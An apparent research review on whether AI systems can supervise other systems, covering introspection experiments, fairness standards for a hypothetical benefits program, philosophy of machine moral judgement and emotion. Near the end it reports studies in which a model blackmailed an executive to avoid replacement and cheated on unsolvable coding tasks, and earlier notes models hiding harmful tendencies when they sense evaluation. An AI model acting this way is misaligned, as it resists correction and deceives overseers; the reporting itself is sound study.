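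The same study raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent by weakening its learned tendency to refuse requests, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. The gain may mostly reflect a greater readiness to report a detection, rather than better self-knowledge. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 afterwards. It was about the same before if the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1 per cent, but about 1.3 if that rate was 0.5 per cent. Wording can also have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving one version of Llama a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, but had the opposite effect on a smaller Qwen model.

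Singh and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model's report to depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and requires the model to represent those states as its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without introspecting in this sense.

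To separate the two possibilities, they added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish them. The models seemed to respond to anything odd, whether it came from outside or inside.

Even a vague sense that something is odd could be useful to a supervisor, because it gives a reason to escalate, and the person who takes over can look for the cause. But an AI supervisor that cannot tell whether the problem lies in the document under review or in itself cannot direct that person to the right check. If the document is strange, the reviewer should examine the document, but a fault in the supervisor makes its other recent judgements suspect as well.

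Two other tests of machine metacognition held up less well when Singh and colleagues examined them. In one, from 2025, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. Many of the groupings followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical, so the model could have predicted the group without the knowledge of its own activity that the test seemed to require. When Singh and colleagues used a grouping unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it could have achieved by always naming the more common group.

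A 2026 test gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly the learned belief and the prompted one would each influence its internal activity. Llama was right in 46 per cent of cases for one belief and 54 per cent for the other. A simple classifier given only the two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right in 50 and 55 per cent. In both tests, a model could do as well by guessing from the text as by knowing anything about itself.

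### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), examines which parts of its own activity a model can report. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's activations would affect the chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 varied texts to get a pattern for each word. The J-space is their name for the space that a small number of these patterns can describe at any one time. It is named after the Jacobian, the table of rates of change used in the calculation.

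They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said "rugby". To see whether the J-space played a special role, they split their representations of various concepts into the part inside it and the part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation.

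This shows that the model's answer depended on its internal state and wasn't just a guess based on training text. It also suggests that a model can't directly report most of its processing. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with people, and point to earlier work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, reproduced the main findings on an open model, though he expects the method to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

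But reporting a thought is different from knowing whether it is right. The model can output "rugby" because the pattern for rugby is present, without representing anything about its own reliability. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of Lindsey's injection experiment, in which the model usually named the injected concept. They had started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the result is evidence that the model can name an injected concept, but not that it can notice one.

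The researchers found hints of self-monitoring. The word "damn" appeared in the J-space after the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when it was being evaluated, which suggests it had some knowledge of its situation. That knowledge is a drawback in a supervisor, because when the researchers removed these patterns, some models showed harmful tendencies they had otherwise concealed.

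Dehaene and Naccache call such findings preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They recommend testing whether the J-space also represents the model's confidence, its errors and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. An AI supervisor would need to represent these to escalate at the right time. For now, the practical check is to compare an AI's stated confidence with how often it is right, which would expose Chloe's overconfidence.

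## Ethical judgement and the recognition of harm

Comparing a supervisor's confidence with their accuracy requires somebody to know the right answers. Somebody usually does when an agent deletes a colleague's work, but in other cases people can agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it harmed anyone.

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide who receives housing support. Over a year, the program handles 10,000 applications:

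| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible under the written rules | 8,100 | 800 |
| Eligible but refused | 162 | 80 |
| Ineligible and refused | 810 | 180 |
| Ineligible but approved | 90 | 20 |
| All refusals | 972 (10.8%) | 260 (26%) |

The program decides 96.5 per cent of applications correctly under the written rules. It also refuses people born abroad 2.4 times as often as everyone else. The gap is wider among eligible people, with 10 per cent of those born abroad refused compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. A caseworker who reviews refusals one at a time sees a plausible reason in each file, such as "income record incomplete", but not these overall rates.

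### From seeing an act to seeing a harm

*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) distinguishes labels that describe from labels that evaluate. A program that analyses camera images might report a man, a black bag and an indoor setting, which are all descriptions. "Suspicious" describes the man but also implies that something is wrong with him, so philosophers call it a thick evaluative term. "Bad" is a thin term because it evaluates him while describing almost nothing. Two guards can agree that a man in a ski mask is alone and biting his nails, yet disagree about whether he is suspicious. Similarly, two caseworkers can agree that a program refused an applicant over a missing payslip but disagree about whether that was unfair.

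In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: noticing a moral issue, judging what is right, being motivated to do it and following through. He did not think people always work through them in that order, and someone can be good at one and poor at another.

The caseworker notices a moral issue if she realises that the missing payslips mostly belong to people whose former employers are abroad, and that some of these people may lose their homes. Rest called this moral sensitivity, which is different from the sensitivity that d′ measures. She then has to judge whether the refusals are unfair, given that the office has a legitimate reason to ask for proof of income. If she decides they are, she must care more about the unfairness than about finishing her files by five o'clock. Finally, she has to reopen the cases and persist when her manager objects.

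Going from seeing a trace to recognising it as harmful requires both noticing and judging. The other two components are close to what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions and self-control. Separating the components helps an organisation choose a remedy. A seminar on theories of justice might improve the caseworker's judgement, but it would do little if she never saw the payslips as a moral issue. The staff who processed Robodebt notices may well have noticed a problem and judged it correctly, but then given in to pressure to meet their targets.

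Noticing is perhaps the hardest component to test, because any question about fairness reveals the issue. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, describes an Aristotelian version called moral perception, the capacity to see what matters morally in a particular situation. On this view, a perceptive caseworker sees the missing payslip as a problem before she applies any rule to it.

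### Contested harms and missing answers

If the caseworker does notice the pattern and flags all 260 refusals of people born abroad, her hit rate depends on whom the office asks to judge whether those refusals were harmful.

One official holds that a refusal is harmful if the applicant was eligible. By that standard the program made 242 harmful refusals, and the caseworker flagged 80 of them, a hit rate of 33 per cent. She also flagged 180 of the 990 harmless refusals, a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent. Her d′ is about 0.5, which is poor. A second official holds that everyone is entitled to a process that does not disadvantage people like them. By that standard the program wronged exactly the 260 people she flagged, including those whom a fair process would also have refused, so her hit rate is 100 per cent and she raised no false alarms.

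She flagged the same files both times. The officials agree about what is in the files, so reading them more carefully would not settle which score is right. She has no hit rate until somebody chooses between the standards, as with the hiring program that selected fewer women.

Their disagreement resembles a distinction that Corrêa and colleagues draw between substantive fairness, which concerns particular goals such as an equal distribution of benefits, and procedural fairness, which concerns the process. They also distinguish individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, under which different groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. Individual and group fairness can conflict. Even if the program made no mistakes, it would refuse 20 per cent of applicants born abroad and 10 per cent of the others, because eligibility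 differs between the groups. To bring both rates to 10 per cent, the office would have to approve 100 people who do not qualify or change the eligibility rules. A critic might reply that the rules are the problem, if they demand documents that foreign employers seldom issue.

American courts have had a similar dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both standards. A supervisor told only to look for unfairness could therefore justify either flagging the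 program or clearing it.

The law does not settle the matter for the benefits office. Corrêa and colleagues found only five mentions of fairness in the 144 pages of the EU AI Act, and no definition in its binding text. The preamble associates fairness with equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and the absence of discriminatory effects, but does not explain what to do when these conflict.

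The office can address this by declaring a standard before review begins. It might decide that a refusal is harmful if the applicant met the written criteria, and that the program is harmful if it refuses eligible people from one group more than one and a half times as often as other eligible people. The caseworker then has a hit rate of 33 per cent for individual refusals, and the program fails the group test by a wide margin. Anyone who reports such a hit rate should include the standard. Declaring a standard makes measurement possible, but the standard may still be unjust. An office could choose one that its program already meets, which is a good reason to publish it and let applicants challenge it.

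When people cannot agree on a standard, the office can still agree on a procedure. In a hypothetical example, five panellists, including people who have claimed benefits themselves, each judge the same 100 refusals before discussing them. All five consider 30 harmful and 50 harmless, and they split on the other 20. A supervisor flags 27 of the agreed harms, 5 of the agreed harmless cases and 12 of the disputed ones. On the agreed cases, the hit rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent. Counting every disputed case as harmful lowers the hit rate to 78 per cent, while counting them all as harmless raises the false-alarm rate to 24 per cent. Reporting that range would be more honest than using a majority vote, which would hide the split, especially if the people outvoted are those the program refuses most often.

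### The case against machine judgement

If supervision needs this kind of judgement, an AI supervisor may be unable to provide it. Robbins thinks machines should stick to descriptions. In his example, a program may report that a person is "loitering" and "solitary", but a human must decide whether that makes them suspicious. Besides individual mistakes, he worries that when an opaque program calls someone suspicious, people lose control over which facts justify the label. The program may have learned to treat a person's race as one of those facts.

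In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues that nobody can say how effective a machine is at making evaluations. An engineer can measure how well a program finds cats by checking its answers against photographs of cats, but in his view nobody can check evaluations this way. He adds that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires and should not be in a position to change people's values. He also argues that people assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply.

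The argument about effectiveness is strong for contested cases, such as the two officials' dispute, but weaker where nearly everyone agrees. For example, Anthropic's monitor made an evaluative judgement whenever it blocked a command, and the researchers could score those judgements because they had chosen clearly dangerous commands. Human evaluations also lack an answer key, so the argument would count against human supervisors too unless they can give better reasons. People often give reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible ones that had little to do with their choices. Language models now give reasons as well, and it is just as uncertain whether those reasons produced the verdict.

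Robbins's boundary is also hard to maintain. "Loitering" already implies some disapproval, since a man standing in the same place could be waiting for a friend. Even a program that reports only facts has to select which ones to include. If it reports "missed two appointments" but omits that the office changed the times, it has largely made the caseworker's judgement for her.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different case in 2015, about weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. Their first argument runs as follows:

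1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a set of rules.
2. People cannot do this, because however subtle the rules are, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically is plainly wrong.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Many moral philosophers accept something like the second premise. Even those who believe in general moral principles often say that applying them takes sensitivity and imagination. For example, a rule that benefit claimants must supply three payslips needs an exception for someone whose employer has gone bankrupt, and probably other exceptions nobody has thought of yet.

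The first premise applies less well to current systems. A language model learns from an enormous number of examples rather than a complete list of moral rules, and researchers can test whether it has learned to handle exceptions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that a pattern learned from examples is still not judgement, but that claim about what judgement is would not show that the model gets the exceptions wrong.

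Their second argument does not depend on rules. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, and who then obeys every law of war. Something seems wrong with sending him, even though he attacks only legitimate targets. They argue that sending a machine is similarly troubling because it cannot act for the right reasons, or for any reasons at all. They accept that this objection could be outweighed, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

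Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that algorithms do not feel. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. For an algorithm, a value is at most a weighted item on a list. She concludes that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the project of building ethics into machines. He holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of what someone says about it depends partly on the life they have led. If he is right, advice on whether to report a colleague means something different when it comes from someone who has had to do it.

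Jenkins and Purves (2016) point out in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that giving machines the missing capacities would not solve the problem. A machine with a mental life rich enough for empathy might also have moral standing, and people would then have to justify making it work for them.

### Reliable judgement without a mind

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to separate moral agency from the mind, an approach they called "mind-less morality". They argued that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. In their view, an agent at a suitable level is anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has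 no free will, feelings or responsibility.

On this account, a monitor that learns from past cases could be a moral agent, while the filter that would have saved the git branches could not, because it never adapts. Many philosophers think this definition of moral agency is too broad, but a supervisor does not need to be a moral agent to detect harm.

A supervisor is good at detecting harm if it flags the right cases, whatever its reasons. Suppose a caseworker who acts for excellent reasons misses 20 of every 100 wrongful refusals of housing support, while a program that has no reasons misses 5, with the same false-alarm rate. With the program, 15 more people keep their support, and they have little reason to care that nobody empathised with them. Véliz, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, give grounds for thinking that the program cannot be blamed for the five it misses, so a person must still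 answer for the decision to rely on it, but they give no reason to think that it catches fewer wrongful refusals.

This reply has limits. The 95 hits count as hits only under a standard that somebody chose, and applying a contested standard accurately does not make it legitimate. A judge's reasons also matter in practice because they affect performance on new cases. A program that flags wrongful refusals because they happen to come from one district office, like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, could fail as soon as that office closes. So measuring detection still requires a version of right reasons, in that the supervisor must respond to whatever makes the refusal wrong.

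### Sounding right and judging consistently

Language models can give moral advice that people like. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o, released in 2024, with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Earlier in the research, people also preferred an older model's moral explanations to those written by a representative sample of Americans.

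These ratings measure how good the advice seemed. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so a survey may not be able to get closer to measuring correctness, but a fluent and considerate tone could raise all four ratings at once. This matters for supervision because a caseworker might get useful help from such a model and also be slow to notice when its advice is bad.

Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself without knowing the correct answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias than people when the greater good conflicted with a moral rule. Omission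 bias is a tendency to prefer doing nothing, even when the consequences are as bad as those of acting, or worse.

A second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers turned the question around. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The researchers compared versions of models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

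Letting an act through is an omission, so a supervising model that prefers inaction would tend to have a strict criterion for intervening. A bias towards answering "no" would also make its criterion depend on how the question is worded. If the model answers no to both "Should the office overturn this refusal?" and "Should the office let this refusal stand?", the refusal stands under the first wording, but the office overturns it under the second. The study did not test models as supervisors, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Anyone can run the same check on a current model in an afternoon by asking each question both ways.

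Consistency is necessary for good judgement and far from enough. A program that refused everyone born abroad would be perfectly consistent.

Other researchers grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. The more than 23,000 points cover things such as identifying who is affected, weighing the trade-offs and making a workable recommendation. A model can score well whichever conclusion it reaches, which suits cases where more than one is defensible. Neither a model's size nor its results on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted its score. An office should therefore not assume that a model which writes excellent code will also be good at recognising an unfair refusal.

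A grading list like this can show that a model mentioned the applicant's lost home, but not whether the loss affected the verdict. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) addresses this gap by distinguishing moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. It identifies three obstacles to measuring competence: a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data, real decisions involve many considerations at once, and acceptable answers vary between cultures and communities.

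A tester can look for more than imitation by using unfamiliar cases and varying the details. In the benefits example, the tester might change the applicant's name, which should make no difference, and then add a disabled child to the household, which perhaps should. A model that reacts to the name and ignores the child is not judging the case on its merits, even if it writes well about fairness. The tester still has to decide which details ought to matter, so this method reduces the disagreement over standards but doesn't remove it. The same test works on people, although a caseworker may remember the first version of the file when judging the second.

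### Training human judgement

Human supervisors do not automatically have good moral judgement either. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticise laws for calling for human oversight as though people could already do it. They want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach oversight as a skill that combines knowledge of AI, ethical discernment and awareness of human needs, including the need to restrain harmful demands people make of AI systems. They argue that AI literacy courses mostly teach how a system works and how to use it, which does not prepare people to question what it is doing. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it to later work.

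In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) try out moral exercises, which are structured group activities in which people practise judging a realistic AI system. The format is partly inspired by the way early monastic communities reached decisions. Participants first write down the risks they see and choose the one that matters most to them, then do the same with recommendations. Sitting in a circle, they read their choices aloud without explaining or defending them, while the others write down what they hear. Each person then picks someone else's recommendation that seems important. In the full version, small groups then agree on a shortlist.

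Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024:

| Participants | System they considered | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan | The company's own assistant for searching internal documents | 4 hours |
| 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany | A fictional university's AI tutor | 90 minutes |
| 15 students at a German university | A chatbot offering academic, career and emotional support | 90 minutes |

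Only the Milan group had time for the shortlist, and only its members filled in a questionnaire. They gave the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness, and all fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They also raised concerns a technical audit could easily miss, such as colleagues talking to each other less once they could ask the assistant. The company used a report of the results to develop the system further.

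The specialists at the workshop did less well than the Milan employees in one respect. They tended to write stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop", which Crafa and Scantamburlo take as a possible sign that they were only partly engaged with the case. The Milan employees were discussing a tool that would change their own jobs. If that explains the difference, knowing the vocabulary of AI ethics may be a poor predictor of who will notice a particular harm. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two groups were small and had different tasks and time limits.

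Working in a group can also leave out some members' concerns. One student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. Some workshop participants worried that the final synthesis could overlook marginal views. An office that used such a group to decide what counts as harm would need to record the views the group did not adopt.

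Some participants asked what guaranteed that their recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, but that people can say what makes a decision process good. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise as a way to settle standards, but it leaves open whether the exercise makes anyone better at supervising. The pilots had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants noticed more harm afterwards, and Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is difficult to measure. Participants are also told to look for risks, whereas a caseworker with a pile of refusals is not.

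Practice might also matter because people could lose their judgement by handing moral decisions to machines. Yang argues that this danger is limited because a machine cannot bear responsibility, so people cannot pass the decision on to it and have a reason to keep deliberating. As a prediction, this is hard to believe, because pilots and doctors also have to answer for their decisions and have still shown automation bias.

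A fairer test of moral exercises would use the files themselves. An office could randomly assign caseworkers to an exercise or an ordinary briefing. A month later, it could place a few refusals that are harmful by its declared standard among their normal work, without telling them when. It could then compare how many harmful and harmless refusals each group flagged, to see whether the exercise had changed what caseworkers noticed or only how they talked about it.

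## Emotional capacity and whether a supervisor must feel

A caseworker may reopen a refused applicant's file because she is alarmed to read that the applicant faces eviction on Friday. If good supervision requires reactions like hers, an AI system that feels nothing could not supervise properly. Whether good supervision requires them depends on what "emotional capacity" means, because the phrase covers at least three abilities.

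### Recognising distress, being moved by it and feeling

Recognising emotion means being able to tell what someone else feels, for example that the writer of a curt letter is frightened. Being moved means treating that person's distress as a reason to help. Feeling means experiencing an emotion oneself, such as dread or pity.

A person can have one of these without the others. A fraudster may recognise a widow's loneliness accurately and use it to rob her. An experienced emergency nurse may respond at once to a patient's panic while feeling calm. Someone upset by a photograph of an injured child may simply turn the page.

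Corrêa and colleagues count empathy among the reasons for human oversight. They describe it as an ability to understand and react, both emotionally and cognitively, to other people's emotions and circumstances, which combines all three abilities. They add that AI by its nature lacks emotions. This would matter less if a supervisor only had to recognise distress and be moved by it.

### Why feeling might be necessary

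One argument for feeling is that it helps a supervisor recognise harm. The caseworker may sense that something is wrong with a refusal before she can say what, and the unease makes her read the file again. Another is that feeling helps motivate her to act, and so helps to supply what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Reopening the case will annoy her manager and put her behind on her targets, and knowing that the refusal is unfair may not be enough to make her do it anyway.

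Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes the much stronger claim that only a being with a central nervous system can feel pain, joy and love, and that a being without these feelings cannot fully appreciate what its actions do to others. He draws partly on Véliz's argument about pain. He compares AI systems to psychopaths, who can imitate empathy without having it, and warns that an AI system could abandon its ethics "in a single processing cycle".

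Stewart offers no measurements of whether beings that feel notice more harm. His worry about sudden change is reasonable, but an organisation can partly check for it by repeating the same test cases after every update. Human judgement also changes without warning, as it did when Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Stewart's comparison with psychopaths assumes that they hurt people because they lack feelings, and the evidence on that is mixed.

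### Gut feelings and the gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known scientific account of how emotion guides decisions. He wanted to explain why patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, functioned poorly in social life but did adequately on standard cognitive tests. According to *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, he proposed that the body reacts to good and bad outcomes and that these reactions, which he called somatic markers, return when a similar choice comes up. Researchers look for them in changes in heart rate and in how well the skin conducts electricity.

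The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ:

| Deck | Average win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $100 | 5 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | −$250 |
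| C | $50 | 5 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | +$250 |

Patients with the brain damage made choices that did not serve their long-term interests. Damasio's group reported that healthy players did better, and Damasio believed their brains were learning to signal a bad deck before they turned the card.

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* sets out several objections to the somatic marker hypothesis. Players may work out the best decks by reasoning, healthy players differ widely in their strategies, and it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice. Defenders reply that these objections do not refute the hypothesis, and that studies of brain injuries, brain imaging and drugs also support it. Some critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning, which Damasio did not claim.

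Deck B raises a more serious problem for the idea that feelings will alert a supervisor to rare harm. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which healthy players preferred deck B, even though it loses as much overall as deck A. Ten cards from deck B bring $1,000 in wins and a single loss of $1,250. The players apparently responded to how often they won and gave too little weight to the size of the rare loss.

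An AI agent that works well for weeks and then deletes a shared branch produces the same pattern of results. If healthy emotions do not steer players away from their own rare losses, a supervisor should not rely on emotions to warn of a rare loss to someone else. The supervisor may also never learn about the loss, and then their body has no bad outcome to react to.

### What psychopaths know and what they do

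Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and remorse. If people need emotions to recognise harm, psychopaths should be bad at recognising it.

The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task first used on children, as *Psychopaths and blame* explains. The researcher describes an act and asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopaths Blair tested did not reliably distinguish conventional wrongs, such as talking in class, from moral wrongs, such as hitting. One explanation is that they did not empathise with the victims, and so did not see suffering as a reason not to do something even if the rules allow it.

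However, they unexpectedly tended to treat conventional wrongs as moral ones, so they condemned too much. In signal detection terms, this could mean low sensitivity to the difference or a very loose criterion for calling something morally wrong. Blair's participants were confined in psychiatric hospitals and may have wanted to show how seriously they took rules. His sample was also small.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues report a version of the test that made this strategy harder. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, so condemning everything equally would no longer work. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, although some narrower components of the score did. The result undermines the claim that psychopaths in general cannot tell what is morally wrong,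 but it leaves open whether particular emotional deficits make it harder to tell.

Other studies separate judging from acting. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to help several. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially those related to weak emotion, more often said they would do the harmful act, but they were no more likely to say it was acceptable. This suggests that feeling affects what people are willing to do more than what they recognise as wrong.

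The pattern is not entirely consistent. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, the total psychopathy score had no meaningful link with moral decisions, but its components were linked to them in different ways. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers in which psychopathy seemed to affect both people's knowledge of what society considers wrong and their own standards. All of these studies used hypothetical questions, and being willing to sacrifice one person for several is different from ignoring a wrongful refusal.

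Psychopaths also have some emotions, so their behavior doesn't show how a being with none would behave. Stewart says that they fake empathy to pursue selfish goals. Those goals may explain as much of the danger as their lack of empathy does, and an AI supervisor might lack both empathy and selfish goals.

### The case against empathy

Some critics think empathy makes moral judgement worse. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that people do not need it to recognise a wrong. They condemn tax fraud, for example, without imagining a victim's feelings. He also thought that anger and guilt move people to act more strongly than empathy does. Prinz believes that moral judgements rest on emotion, so he was not recommending supervisors without emotions.

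In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom distinguishes empathy, feeling what another person feels, from compassion, wanting that person to be well. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it shows one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People also tend to feel empathy for those who are attractive, nearby or similar to themselves.

One of his examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants read about a gravely ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more. Participants were more likely to move her up if the researchers had asked them to imagine her feelings. A caseworker could make the same mistake by favoring an applicant who writes a moving letter over one who writes only "please reconsider".

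Compassion may also weaken as the number of victims rises. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people in need. The difference did not appear in a later replication with about 1,000 participants, so the effect may be small or depend on the setting.

Even if her compassion did not fade, a caseworker could feel deeply for each person whose file she opened and still never discover that the benefits program wrongly refused people born abroad more often than others. Someone has to count the refusals to find that pattern. Compassion may motivate them to start, but it does not help them count.

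### What feeling costs human supervisors

Content moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules, including images of violence and child abuse. Ruth Spence and her colleagues surveyed 213 of them for a study published in 2024. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who were more frequently exposed to disturbing material reported more distress and secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. Support from colleagues seemed to reduce the effect.

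The survey measured everything at a single point in time, so it cannot prove that the material caused the distress. More severe cases emerged in a lawsuit in Kenya, where a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. People who sue are likely to be among the worst affected, so this figure does not show how common the disorder is among moderators.

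A supervisor who feels every harm may therefore not last long in the job, or may go numb. But reducing the emotional impact does not have to reduce detection. In 2020, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tested screens that blurred disturbing images and let reviewers reveal parts of them when needed. Some designs lowered the emotional impact on paid online workers without making them slower or less accurate. This is encouraging, although harm is much easier to recognise in a violent image than in a benefits file.

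AI systems might avoid these effects altogether. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists immunity to fatigue and a likely lack of conscious experience among the ways AI differs from people. Both would be advantages in a job that consists of looking at terrible things, provided the system could still recognise what it was looking at.

### Tests of emotional understanding

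*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on five established tests. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original validation studies.

Two of the tests are about understanding emotions. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose the emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel. The answer is relief. The other three tests are about managing emotions, such as deciding how to respond when a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry and a meeting begins in ten minutes.

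Some of the questions are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. Schlegel and colleagues partly addressed this by asking ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests. Across five studies with 467 people, the new tests were about as difficult as the originals, and people's scores on the two versions were moderately correlated (0.46). Writing a workable test requires more than remembering answers, though the model was given the original questions as examples.

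The comparison with humans is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it looks. For some of the tests, the people were Australian undergraduates or paid online workers, and professional supervisors might do better. More importantly, the tests measure recognition of emotions and knowledge of what usually helps. Every question is clearly about emotion and comes with a short list of answers, while a supervisor reading a file about missing payslips gets no such hints. A high score also does not show that a model would change its priorities in response to distress that nobody had asked it about.

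### Emotion representations inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something closer to being moved. The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's activations as it processed the stories, much as Lindsey had done for single words. They call these patterns emotion vectors.

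These patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises a test in which a user reported taking a dose of a common painkiller. When the researchers changed only the dose, raising it to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. In another case, a user wanted to increase spending among young, poorer mobile game players who showed signs of problem gambling. The "angry" pattern was active while the model reasoned about the harm and weakened after the model refused.

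The researchers then strengthened or weakened particular patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model learned that its company would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72 per cent, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it.

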